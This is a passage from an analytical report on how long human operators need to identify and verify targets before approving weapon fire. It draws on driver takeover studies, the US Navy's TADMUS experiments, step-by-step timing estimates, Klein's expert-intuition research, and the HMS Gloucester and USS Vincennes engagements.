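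The 25.7 s is how long one person took with no reason to hurry, so it doesn't show how long they needed. Liang and colleagues report that people generally take longer to respond when they have more time, and *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* calls for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. In urgent experiments, a driver may grab the wheel before understanding anything. Neither kind of experiment directly measures how long people need to reach a stated level of accuracy.

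The spread matters for weapons because most takeover times are short but a few are much longer. As an invented example, suppose that the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, with a median of 3 s and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the natural-log scale. The mean is then about 3.6 s, and 38 percent of people need longer than that. Covering 95 percent of people takes 8 s, and covering 99 percent takes 12 s. If two operators both have to be ready and their times are independent, 8 s is enough for only about 90 percent of pairs. Nobody can therefore turn an average from these studies into a rule for weapons, such as a five-second pause, without first deciding what share of operators may need longer.

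Many experiments give drivers 7 s. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested whether this is enough. Their 57 drivers each took over nine times in a simulator, 7 s before they would have hit an obstacle. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more time. The researchers summarized the preferences as:

preferred total time = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

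A driver who took over in 2 s would therefore want about 7.9 s in total, and one who took 5 s would want about 10.4 s. Drivers also performed best when they had 5 or 6 s left after taking over. But all the drivers had the same 7 s, so those with the most time left were those who had reacted fastest, and the experiment can't show that slower drivers would have done equally well with a few more seconds.

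It did give another reason to distrust people's sense of time. Drivers who had been doing a harder memory task came closer to a collision but didn't report needing measurably more time than the others.

More time can also do harm. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues found recommended times of 5 to 15 s and warned that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. An air defense operator might similarly learn to ignore early warnings if many of them are about contacts that turn out to be harmless.

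### Handing tasks between pilots and computers

Vogl and colleagues tested Army aviators, who were closer to weapon operators than the drivers were. The aviators averaged 2,590 flight hours and supervised a computer that could take over any of their four tasks. In some sessions, the computer suggested a change and the pilot decided whether to make it. In others, the computer took over tasks or returned them automatically. The researchers also varied whether an extra panel showed the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change.

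| Comprehension score (0 to 1) | Pilot decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra panel | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| With the extra panel | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Pilots understood less of what the computer was doing when it switched tasks by itself. This may be partly because the test asked which tasks the computer had been handling, which was easier to answer for a pilot who had just made the switch. Pilots did slightly better on perception when the computer controlled the switching, meaning they noticed more of what was on the screen.

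The result somewhat supports keeping a human in the loop, since an operator who has to approve each change has more reason to follow it. It also suggests that showing a machine's reasoning does not always help, since comprehension was lower with the extra panel, perhaps because pilots had to spend time reading it. The report's text and its table of averages contradict each other on projection, so that result is best ignored. The researchers did not measure how many seconds the pilots needed to recover after an unexpected switch, which a time standard would require.

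### From the road to the operator's console

An operator who has followed the air picture for an hour has a considerable advantage over a driver who looks up from a tablet. The operator already knows the regular traffic, the positions of friendly ships and the contacts they identified earlier, so when a new aircraft appears, they have one object to understand instead of six. Samuel's comparison group, who drove without interruption, is therefore a better model for this operator than the drivers who had looked away.

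Even that comparison may be too favorable, because those drivers were steering and many operators only watch. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. Lu and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who controlled a simulated car remembered dangerous vehicles better than passengers did, and another in which drivers spotted hazards more slowly than people watching a video. After an hour of uneventful monitoring, an operator may also have stopped paying close attention.

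Having many contacts can also eliminate the advantage. Lu and colleagues chose four and six cars partly because earlier research had found that people can track about five moving objects. An air defense operator may have dozens of contacts on the screen and has to rely on software to decide which deserve attention.

A driver also sees the other cars directly, while an operator sees only symbols that may be wrong. The cars in the clips kept to their lanes and speeds, but an attacker may fly along a civil air route or imitate a harmless aircraft until the last moment. Evidence that the attacker doesn't control helps to identify such a contact, but watching it for 20 s instead of 7 might only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

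Drivers can also act before they fully understand. In the 2020 experiment, Lu and colleagues found that unsure drivers often chose to brake, which reduces the force of a collision whatever the other cars do. A driver who has actually taken control can then correct the steering as the situation becomes clearer, and some studies suggest that drivers need 20 to 40 s to stabilize the car fully. An operator has no equivalent of braking, because holding fire may let a missile through and firing may destroy an airliner. After launch, the crew can correct a mistake only if they can abort the interceptor in flight.

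## How long identification and verification take in trials and task analysis

For weapon crews, the closest equivalent to the driving experiments is the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, which began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Researchers put naval officers in a simulated combat information center, the room from which a warship's crew runs its sensors and weapons, and presented them with simulated aircraft that might be about to attack.

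### Crews with standard displays

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe ten pilot sessions, each with three scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, ignored its warnings and eventually flew away. Because the aircraft never attacked, the researchers couldn't score a crew by the outcome and instead counted mistakes in how the crew worked.

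Observers noted nearly 150 errors, and about a quarter of them were delays. Crews were slow to respond to a contact 15 times, slow to start following it closely 12 times and late with a standard warning 10 times. They issued a warning too early only twice. In six cases, a crew failed to verify a reported track.

Crews also rarely took actions that might have revealed a pilot's intent. Only one crew changed course to see whether the aircraft would turn to follow the ship. A few crews aimed their fire-control radar at the aircraft, which can prompt a pilot to react, but most of them did so to prepare to shoot rather than to learn more.

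The main test of standard displays involved six pairs of officers, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, report that each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention, plus background traffic. Other Navy personnel working for the researchers filled the four supporting positions.

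The researchers counted errors that could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment, and found an average of 14, with a range from 9 to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Twice, they fired on an aircraft too soon, once before establishing what it was and once before warning it. The researchers counted both as errors because the officers had skipped these steps, without deciding whether the aircraft were legitimate targets.

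Much of the difficulty came from having to remember earlier heights. The standard display showed only a contact's current height, as a number. An officer who checked three or four contacts a minute had 15 to 20 s for each. To notice that an aircraft had descended from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in the past minute, the officer had to remember the first figure while checking several other contacts, then subtract.

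Officers often made mistakes in the earlier tests. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists typical ones, such as confusing track 7003 with track 7033 or remembering a climbing aircraft as a descending one. Some officers also kept their first assessment of a contact for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

### What a better display changed

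Morrison's team built a display to reduce how much crews had to remember. It drew each contact's past height and distance as a line, marked the range of both sides' weapons and showed when each required action was due. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. Eight expert crews each did two scenarios with the new display and two without it, for 32 runs in all.

The researchers asked the officers at set times which contacts concerned them most and compared the answers with a list from five independent experts. Crews with the new display named more of the right contacts early in the scenario and halfway through. By the end there was no clear difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Crews with the display were also more likely to take defensive measures in time against an imminent threat, but they didn't issue more warnings.

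This is good evidence that a display can help a crew notice sooner which contacts matter. It is weaker evidence about identification, because a crew can name the most worrying contact without establishing what it is. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often crews misidentified contacts or how many seconds any decision took. They also tested only a few crews, who were unusually experienced but had little practice with the new display.

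Recordings of the crews give a better idea of where time goes. About a fifth of all messages were clarifications, in which someone repeated, explained or corrected information about a contact. With the new display, a smaller share of these were about speed, height and radar emissions. Questions about where a contact was on the map were as common as before, because the researchers hadn't linked the new display to the map.

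*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a panel where an officer could move the cursor over an entry to see which radar an aircraft was using, which type of aircraft carries that radar and which missile it might launch. Without the panel, the officer had to ask the electronic warfare operator and wait for an answer.

### Which evidence officers check

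How long identification takes also depends on how much evidence a person consults. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarize studies of Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air defense jobs. The researchers found 18 cues that such people use to judge an aircraft, but a typical assessment used only 6 to 13 of them. The six most important, in order, were:

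1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. its height
5. how close it was to a civil air route
6. its radar emissions

People checked the cues in a fairly fixed order. They first formed an idea of what the aircraft was, such as an airliner, and then checked whether each cue fitted. Liebhaber and Feher turned this into a model in which a person stops after the six main cues if all of them fit and continues if one doesn't. An ordinary airliner is therefore quicker to assess than an odd contact, which can take about twice as many checks. Threat ratings from a computer version of the model correlated reasonably well (0.71) with those of 17 experienced people.

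The researchers found no sign that anyone dropped their first idea of what the aircraft was, even after looking at more cues that conflicted with it. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, people explained the data in a way that fit their first idea. For example, an officer who believes that a contact is an airliner might blame its low altitude on engine trouble. One conflicting cue among the first six was often enough to change how threatening the aircraft seemed. But extra seconds spent on more cues count as verification only if the cues can still change the identification.

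Some cues are also ambiguous on their own. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly report that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, and for these the officer has to combine altitude with other evidence.

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler rule. In each simulated 12-minute scenario, 35 participants, mostly students, classified 30 vessels by counting how many of each vessel's seven features looked suspicious. A vessel with up to two suspicious features was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more was suspect. The features were updated twice during the scenario, so keeping every label current required 90 classifications, or one every 8 s.

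At this pace, people classified about 81 percent of vessels correctly. They recognized only 60 to 75 percent of the suspect vessels, depending on the scenario, and usually labeled the rest uncertain. They also correctly answered only about 60 percent of true-or-false questions about the scenario, when guessing would give 50. People can apparently apply a counting rule fairly well with little grasp of the wider situation. The 8 s is the average time allowed. Schulze and colleagues report no response times, so we don't know how long people took.

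The debate about drones has the same gap. Grigoraș and Mușat argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that operators who analyze every radar track by hand are too slow to stop a swarm. They may be right, but they give no measurements of how long the analysis takes.

### Adding up the steps

Without a direct measurement, the best substitute is to break the work into small steps and add up their durations. Santoro and Kieras (2005) did this with simulated crews in *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*. They programmed each action of an air defense operator, such as pointing at a symbol, clicking, waiting for the data and checking whether the aircraft was approaching. The crews then worked through 90 minutes of traffic with 70 contacts. They took 0.5 s to find an item on the screen.

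Nobody knows exactly how a real operator would organize these steps, so Santoro and Kieras ran a fast and a slow version of their simulation. The simulated people performed about as well as human abilities allow in the fast version, while in the slow one they worked methodically and met the requirements without hurrying.

The estimate below uses the same two-sided approach. Its other durations come from the keystroke-level model, a standard method for predicting how long practiced people take to use a computer. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the model in 1980. It assigns 1.1 s to pointing with a mouse (0.8 to 1.5 s, depending on the target), 0.2 s to pressing a key and 1.35 s to preparing mentally for the next step. For speech, the fast case uses 150 words a minute, a normal conversational rate, and the slow case uses 100, the maximum that international aviation guidance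 recommends on the radio.

Take the step of reading a track. The operator points at the symbol, presses a button, finds three values (course, speed and height) and takes them in with one mental step:

1.1 + 0.2 + (3 × 0.5) + 1.35 ≈ 4 s

An operator who needs a separate mental step for each value takes about 7 s. The other steps work the same way.

| Step | What it includes | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
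| Notice the alert | Finding the symbol; the slow case adds 3 s to finish something else | 2 s | 5 s |
| Read the track | Selecting it and reading three values | 4 s | 7 s |
| Check IFF | Reading the last response, or sending a new query | 2 s | 3 s |
| Compare with air routes | Checking position and height; the slow case includes calling up the routes | 2 s | 5 s |
| Ask a colleague | A 10-word question, a look at the data and a 10-word answer | 10 s | 19 s |
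| Radio a challenge | A 30-word message | 12 s | 18 s |
| Wait for the pilot's reply | Assumed | 5 s | 20 s |
| Give the order | Five words | 2 s | 3 s |
| Press the button | Pointing and pressing; the slow case adds a mental step | 1 s | 3 s |
| **Total** | | **40 s** | **83 s** |

The message lengths, the 3 s interruption and the pilot's reply time are assumptions, and the reply time matters most. An airline pilot listening on the right frequency might answer almost at once, while another might be talking to a controller or not hear the call.

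A crew can shorten the total by working in parallel. Suppose one person starts the radio challenge as soon as the crew has read the track, while a second checks IFF and the air routes and a third answers the question about radar emissions. The second and third people finish before the pilot replies, so their work adds no time. The crew then needs 26 s in the fast case and 56 s in the slow one, about a third less than one person doing everything in turn.

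| Checks before firing | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Own screen only | 13 s | 26 s |
| Own screen and a colleague, in turn | 23 s | 45 s |
| All checks, in turn | 40 s | 83 s |
| All checks, in parallel | 26 s | 56 s |

In the earlier example, the crew had about 63 s to deal with a missile flying at 300 m/s and 13 s for one flying at 900 m/s. By these figures, a crew working in parallel could do every check against the slower missile and have 7 to 37 s left. Against the faster one, the quickest operator would have just enough time to read the screen and fire. Although a missile can't answer a radio call, the crew makes one because it doesn't yet know that the contact is a missile.

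### What the estimate leaves out

These totals estimate the time needed to collect and read the evidence, and exclude the time needed to decide whether to fire. The 1.35 s mental steps cover routine thinking, such as recalling what to check next, but not weighing an unanswered radio call against a normal IFF response or considering whether the aircraft's radio might be damaged.

Real crews may also be slower than the steps suggest. *Computational GOMS Modeling of a Complex Team Task*, by Kieras and Santoro, compared a similar simulation with Navy crews. The simulation predicted the timing of several actions to within about 10 percent, but it was off by 33 to 46 percent for reporting new tracks and questioning aircraft, which real crews did much later than simulated crews.

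The simulated crews questioned an aircraft as soon as it met the conditions set by Navy experts. Kieras and Santoro couldn't tell why the real crews waited. The experts might have described the job wrongly, the crews might have ignored the rules, or the experiment might have been flawed. There were too few crews to find out, and each organized its work differently. A crew that hesitates 15 s before its first check needs 15 s more than the table shows.

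The estimate also assumes that the operator has only one contact. Someone who divides their attention equally among four contacts needs about 52 s to complete 13 s of work on each, plus the time lost remembering where they left off. For a busy crew, the single-contact assumption is probably the greatest weakness of the figures. Santoro and Kieras's scenario had about 650 changes to contacts in an hour and a half, or one every 8 s.

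Adding people doesn't fully solve this, because they have to tell one another what they find. In the Navy tests that Kieras and Santoro used, crews with a new workstation did at least as well as crews twice their size with the existing equipment. The workstation and the crew size changed together, so we can't separate their effects. Still, the tests show that more people aren't always necessary if each can see more of the evidence.

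The estimate applies to crews who identify aircraft from radar and radio data. A soldier who sees a vehicle through a gunsight has to recognize its shape and markings, often without track history or air routes to consult. The time this takes has to be measured separately, at realistic distances and visibility.

### Waiting for evidence

Part of the time in the table is mental delay, when people are noticing, reading, thinking, talking to one another and moving their hands. The rest is evidence delay, the time before the evidence exists or reaches the ship. The radio challenge and reply take 17 of the 40 s in the fast case and 38 of the 83 s in the slow one.

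A better display shortens mental delay. The TADMUS display showed an aircraft's radar emissions on the operator's own screen, which replaces a conversation of 10 to 19 s with a colleague with a glance of about 2 s. An operator who does every check in turn saves 8 to 17 s. A crew working in parallel saves nothing on this contact, because it is still waiting for the pilot when the colleague's answer arrives. But the colleague gains time to look at other contacts, which may be more valuable.

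Software can also help with part of the challenge. The newer workstation in Santoro and Kieras's study could compose a radio query and read it aloud in a synthetic voice while the operator did something else, but the pilot still had to listen and answer.

Radar adds another delay because it takes more than one detected position to show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, call these positions plots, and a track combines several of them. Even two plots may not be enough, because each height measurement contains some error.

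A short calculation gives the size of this delay. Suppose that the radar measures height every T seconds, that each measurement has a typical error of σ meters, and that the errors are independent. If software fits a straight line through n measurements, the typical error in the estimated rate of climb or descent is:

error in rate = σ / (T × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

The aircraft that fell from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in a minute was descending at about 20 m/s. Suppose σ is 100 m and a rotating radar updates every 5 s. To tell the descent from level flight with reasonable confidence, the crew needs an estimated rate at least twice its typical error, so the error can't exceed 10 m/s. Three measurements give an error of about 14 m/s and four give about 9 m/s, so the crew needs four, which take 15 s from first to last.

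| Situation | Time to establish the descent |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s descent, update every 5 s | 15 s |
| 20 m/s descent, update every 1 s | 10 s |
| 10 m/s descent, update every 5 s | 25 s |

A radar that updates five times as often reduces the wait by only a third, because the aircraft still has to move far enough for the change to stand out from the measurement errors. The TADMUS display would have shown the descent clearly, and the officer would not have had to remember earlier heights. But the line on the display can't be more reliable than the measurements behind it, so a descent that an officer sees after 5 s may be an error.

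Many aircraft carry a transponder that reports their height in steps of 100 feet, which can reveal a descent of 20 m/s sooner, within one or two updates. But the crew can't assume that a possible attacker has a working transponder or that its reports are true.

A pilot's silence also takes time to become informative. Suppose, in an invented example, that 80 percent of innocent pilots answer a challenge within 20 s, that attackers never answer, and that 1 in 100 such contacts is an attacker. A reply within 20 s would then rule out an attack, but the crew can't make the pilot reply. Silence would multiply the odds of an attack by five, from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of just under 5 percent. A crew that treated 20 s of silence as proof of an attack would therefore be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

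Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, describe rules of engagement under which a crew had to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. Territorial airspace extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, or about 22 km, which an aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers in 89 s. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft was often close enough to launch a missile before it had left that airspace. Inexperienced crews frequently mishandled this situation. Practice can help crews decide beforehand what to do, but it can't change where the airspace ends or how fast the aircraft flies.

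Earlier warning gives the crew more time to wait for such evidence. If an aircraft is approaching at 250 m/s, detecting it 10 km further out adds 40 s, enough for a second radio challenge in most of the cases above. A friendly fighter sent to look at the contact can give a more direct answer, but takes longer. If the fighter starts 50 km away and the two aircraft approach each other at a combined 500 m/s, it needs 100 s to reach the contact. To get its report in time, the crew has to send the fighter well before deciding whether to fire.

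## Whether fast expert recognition counts as judgment

The estimate of 26 to 83 s for a full set of checks assumes that a crew gathers its evidence piece by piece, but experienced people sometimes recognize a situation almost at once and act on it. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, has studied such decisions since the 1980s. If he is right about how they work, a person may be able to make a real decision in a few seconds.

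### Acting without comparing options

Klein (2011) recalls in *Insight* that the research he had read implied nobody could make a good decision in less than half an hour. Fire commanders plainly did, so his team asked them how. The researchers expected commanders to narrow their choice to two options and compare them, but the commanders said they hardly ever compared options, and one captain couldn't remember ever making a decision.

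Klein called what they did recognition-primed decision making. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes roughly these steps:

1. The expert recognizes the situation as a familiar type, such as a kitchen fire at the back of a house.
2. This brings to mind which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do.
3. The expert takes the usual response and imagines carrying it out here.
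4. If it works in the imagination, the expert does it. If not, the expert adapts it or tries the next idea, and stops at the first one that works.
5. If something unexpected happens, the expert reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

In the plainest cases, the expert skips the third step and acts immediately.

In one naval example, the third step quickly eliminated an option. When Iranian fighters approached a US cruiser that was escorting a flagship, the obvious defense was chaff, a cloud of reflective material that draws missiles away. The cruiser's electronic warfare coordinator pictured the result and rejected the idea, because the cruiser lay between the fighters and the flagship, and a diverted missile might hit the flagship.

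A person imagining how an option will play out can only test it against what they already know. Klein describes a commander who had to rescue a semi-conscious woman from the supports of a highway sign. He rejected several methods before he thought of lifting her by a firefighter's belt, and he couldn't picture any problem with it. But the belt was made to fit over a thick coat, so she slid out as the crew lifted her. She survived because a second crew had raised a ladder underneath.

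In the Persian Gulf in 1988, the cruiser's captain used the same kind of imagining to identify the two fighters' intent. They circled closer and closer, and one locked its fire-control radar onto a ship, which would have justified shooting. The captain tried to imagine a pilot behaving this way while planning an attack, and couldn't. The pilots were flying in plain view and kept their radars on even when facing away, although Iran had trouble maintaining those radars. Harassment explained all of this behavior. The captain sent warnings, decided how close the fighters could come before the ship would fire, and held fire until they left.

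Here the captain did compare reasons, but for two explanations of the fighters' behavior rather than for two actions. Once the captain concluded it was harassment, holding fire followed. Klein's model therefore includes some slow deliberation, which experts use when the situation is unclear and they have time. The captain had time because the fighters were circling, but would not have had it against a missile.

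Most of the evidence for the model comes from interviews about past incidents. Collins, in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, objects that such stories can't reliably establish causes. People may also tidy up their memories, especially of incidents that ended well. Klein's team did test one prediction experimentally, and found that the first move skilled chess players thought of was usually reasonable. But chess players can see the whole board and identify every piece, while someone deciding whether to fire may have an incomplete view or face a disguised target.

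Whether a decision of this kind can be meaningful within seconds depends on what judgment requires. If the operator has to weigh reasons for and against an identification, the 13 s that the fast missile left in the earlier example will usually be too short. A few seconds may be enough if the operator only has to recognize the contact correctly from the evidence. Because recognition depends on the evidence, it is more than reflexive confirmation, but it doesn't verify the identification.

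### Fifty seconds aboard HMS Gloucester

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was helping to protect the US battleship Missouri, which was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait. At about five in the morning, the Iraqis fired two Silkworms, Chinese-made anti-ship missiles. One veered into the sea. The other came toward the ships, and Michael Riley, a British officer watching Gloucester's radars, judged that it was a missile.

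Gloucester launched two Sea Dart missiles less than 50 s after its radar detected the attack, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Last Stand on Zombie Island's *Battlewagon in the anti-ship missile age, 29 years ago today*. One hit the Silkworm, which fell about 700 yards from Missouri. That time includes aiming, launching and any checks the crew made, so Riley's first recognition must have taken less.

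According to Connors in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, American aircraft were returning to their carrier from the same direction as the missile, and its blip on Riley's radar looked identical to theirs. Riley said afterward that he knew it was a missile because it was moving faster. Specialists who replayed the radar tapes concluded that he couldn't have determined its speed in the time he had.

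Further analysis suggested a different cue. Echoes from the land, known as ground clutter, hide anything flying over the coast until it is some way out to sea. The Silkworm was flying lower than the aircraft, so it stayed hidden longer and first appeared further out. If returning aircraft usually appeared 1 km from the coast and this contact appeared at 3 km (invented figures), someone who had watched many aircraft come back might feel that it had covered the distance too quickly. Riley seems to have noticed a real difference but misunderstood it.

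This explanation fits the facts, but it is a reconstruction, and nobody can check it against what Riley was thinking. The cue also showed only that the contact was low. If an American pilot had come home unusually low that morning, perhaps in a damaged aircraft, the blip would have appeared late too, and the same recognition might have led to friendly fire. We can't infer from one success how often Riley would have been right.

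### When experts can trust their intuition

Klein later worked on this problem with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for showing how intuition goes wrong. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks do not, because they have almost no reliable cues to learn.

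An environment can be regular and still very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, since better moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. Air defense might therefore qualify, though they also found that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for instance, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, where someone is trying to make the books look normal.

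Air defense has a similar division. Operators see routine traffic every day, and its regularity lets them learn what normal looks like. Riley had probably seen few Silkworms or none, but he had watched many returning aircraft, so he had plenty of practice at the part of the task he did well, which was noticing that something didn't fit. Kahneman and Klein count this ability as a sign of real expertise.

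Recognizing an attack is harder than recognizing that something is odd, because real attacks are too rare for most operators to learn from. Feedback can also mislead them. If an aircraft turns away after a warning, the crew may conclude that it deterred an attacker, but an innocent pilot would turn away too. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them. A crew could make a milder version of this mistake by aiming its fire-control radar at an airliner or a nervous fighter pilot and taking the sudden turn that followed as proof of hostility.

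Simulators can supply the missing attacks. Klein, who studied simulator training for the US Air Force, values simulators partly because pilots can practice emergencies that would be too dangerous in the air. But crews learn only the cues the designers thought to include. Proving that an operator has the skill also takes many trials. If someone makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that their true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that an operator fires on fewer than 1 in 100 harmless contacts and misses fewer than 1 in 100 attacks, we would therefore need about 300 harmless contacts and 300 simulated attacks, all without an error.

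Attackers can also deceive operators by studying the cues they rely on. Some cues are easy to fake, such as flying along a civil air route, but faking others puts the attacker at a disadvantage. A missile flying as high as a returning aircraft would have lacked the cue that Riley relied on, but it would also have been detectable from further away. With the radar in the earlier example, raising a missile from 5 to 100 m increases the detection distance from about 28 to 60 km. Expert recognition should hold up better against deception when it depends on cues that attackers can't remove without such a disadvantage.

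Kahneman and Klein found that correct and mistaken intuitions feel alike and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so asking an operator "Are you sure?" before a launch adds little. Knowing before the engagement how the operator has performed on similar contacts would be more informative.

Navy researchers Hutchins and Duffy (1992) took both views seriously. In *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, they planned both tests of whether officers distort evidence to fit what they expect and decision aids based partly on Klein's models. They also noted that in extreme cases there is no clear right answer about whether to shoot, which makes good feedback hard to give even in a simulator.

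### Where experts spend their time

Experts can recognize a situation quickly without being faster at everything. In *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment*, Kobus, Proctor and colleagues (2000) tested 52 US Marines in a command post simulated on a laptop. Each Marine played a battalion commander preparing for a night offensive. Radio reports then revealed that the enemy held ground where friendly troops were supposed to be, so the original orders no longer made sense.

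The Marines had to pick the place on the map that mattered most, and then write new orders. They could change their choice of place as reports came in. The researchers counted the time until a Marine's final choice as assessing the situation, and the time from then until the Marine opened the window for writing orders as choosing a plan. The less experienced group had spent up to 90 days in a command post, and the more experienced group between 91 days and ten years.

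| | More experienced | Less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | 12.6 min | 7.7 min |
| Choosing a plan | 3.1 min | 6.8 min |
| Both stages added together | 15.7 min | 14.5 min |
| Chose the right plan | 87% | 48% |

The experienced Marines took longer than the others to assess the situation, then chose a plan in less than half the time. They spent about 80 percent of the combined time on assessment, while the others spent 53 percent. The total time before starting to write orders didn't differ measurably between the groups, but the experienced Marines were much more likely to choose the right plan. They weren't measurably more confident in their plans, which fits Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence.

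Kobus and colleagues suggest that experts know which information is still to come and wait for it. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports this. It used a fixed description of a battle, with no further reports on the way, and the less experienced Marines were more inclined to wait.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to engagement decisions. The Marines were planning a battalion's movements over minutes, and nobody knows whether the same proportions hold over 13 s. The last change on the map is only a rough sign of when someone understood the situation, because a person may keep thinking after making it. The answers counted as right came from a book of tactical exercises. Because the researchers compared existing groups, the experienced Marines may have differed in ability or training as well as experience.

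Uncertainty had a larger effect on total time than experience did. Marines who began with old and incomplete information took about 18 min to start writing orders, while those who began later in the story with better information took about 8 min. Part of that difference probably came from the first group having to wait for reports that the second already had.

The experiment suggests that the minimum time needed after a recommendation to fire depends on how much of the assessment the operator has already done. An experienced operator who has followed a contact for several minutes may need only a few seconds for the final choice. Someone who first looks at the contact when the machine recommends firing has to fit the whole assessment into the time left. A log that records only the delay between recommendation and approval could therefore show 3 s for a careful decision and 20 s for a poor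 one. The similar total times in the experiment also suggest that duration is a weak measure of decision quality, at least when people have enough time.

### Decisions that their makers can't explain

Riley made the right decision, but the reason he gave for it was apparently wrong. Klein thinks this is normal, because people can't trace where their intuitions come from. Whether such a decision can be meaningful depends on what we want from the human as well as on psychology.

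One argument for counting fast expert recognition as judgment is that people can respond to good evidence without being able to describe it. Kahneman and Klein cite nurses who noticed life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature, which they then used to train other nurses. The nurses' judgments had a sound basis before anyone could explain them, and dismissing them until then would have led to deaths.

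Deliberate analysis does not guarantee a better decision either. In a Marine Corps journal debate, Ball and Jones's *Improving Marine Commanders' Intuitive Decisionmaking Skills* accepted that commanders in battle can usually rely only on intuition, but argued that it usually gives less than the best result. The Marine Corps Association's *Response to 'Improving Marine Commanders' Intuitive Decisionmaking Skills'* countered that preconceptions can enter an analysis just as easily, and that experienced commanders often decide better and faster than staffs who follow a formal procedure. But this defense applies only to skilled commanders, and a rule for weapons has to cover whoever is on duty.

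The case against unexplained decisions is that nobody else can check them in time. If an operator says a contact is descending, a colleague can check its altitude and disagree, but if the operator says only that the contact feels wrong, the colleague has to trust or overrule them. An investigator has the same difficulty afterward, since a single correct result could come from skill or luck. People who want a human in the loop so that someone can answer for an attack may reasonably expect that person to give reasons, particularly if people died.

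There is often time for a short explanation. At the speaking rates used earlier, ten words take 4 to 6 s, which is a small part of the 63 s available against the slower missile but up to almost half of the 13 s against the faster one. An explanation also gives a colleague a claim to test. But if Riley had said that the contact was too fast and a colleague had found no evidence of unusual speed, the crew might have abandoned a correct decision.

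## What recorded engagements show about time and error

Nobody recorded how Michael Riley spent the seconds before HMS Gloucester fired. Mistaken engagements usually leave better records, because investigators collect the computer tapes and question the crew soon afterward. The shootdown that prompted the TADMUS experiments has one of the fullest records. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes destroyed Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

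### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines computer tapes from the cruiser Vincennes with testimony from three ships. The Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's radar detected the airliner almost at once, and the first of two missiles hit it 7 minutes and 8 seconds later.

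| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just airborne | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 ft | The crew tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
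| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | False reports of a descent begin later in this minute |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |

Captain Will Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He gave most of his attention to the gunboats during that time. A shell had stuck in one of the ship's two main guns, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn sent books and loose equipment flying across the combat information center. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

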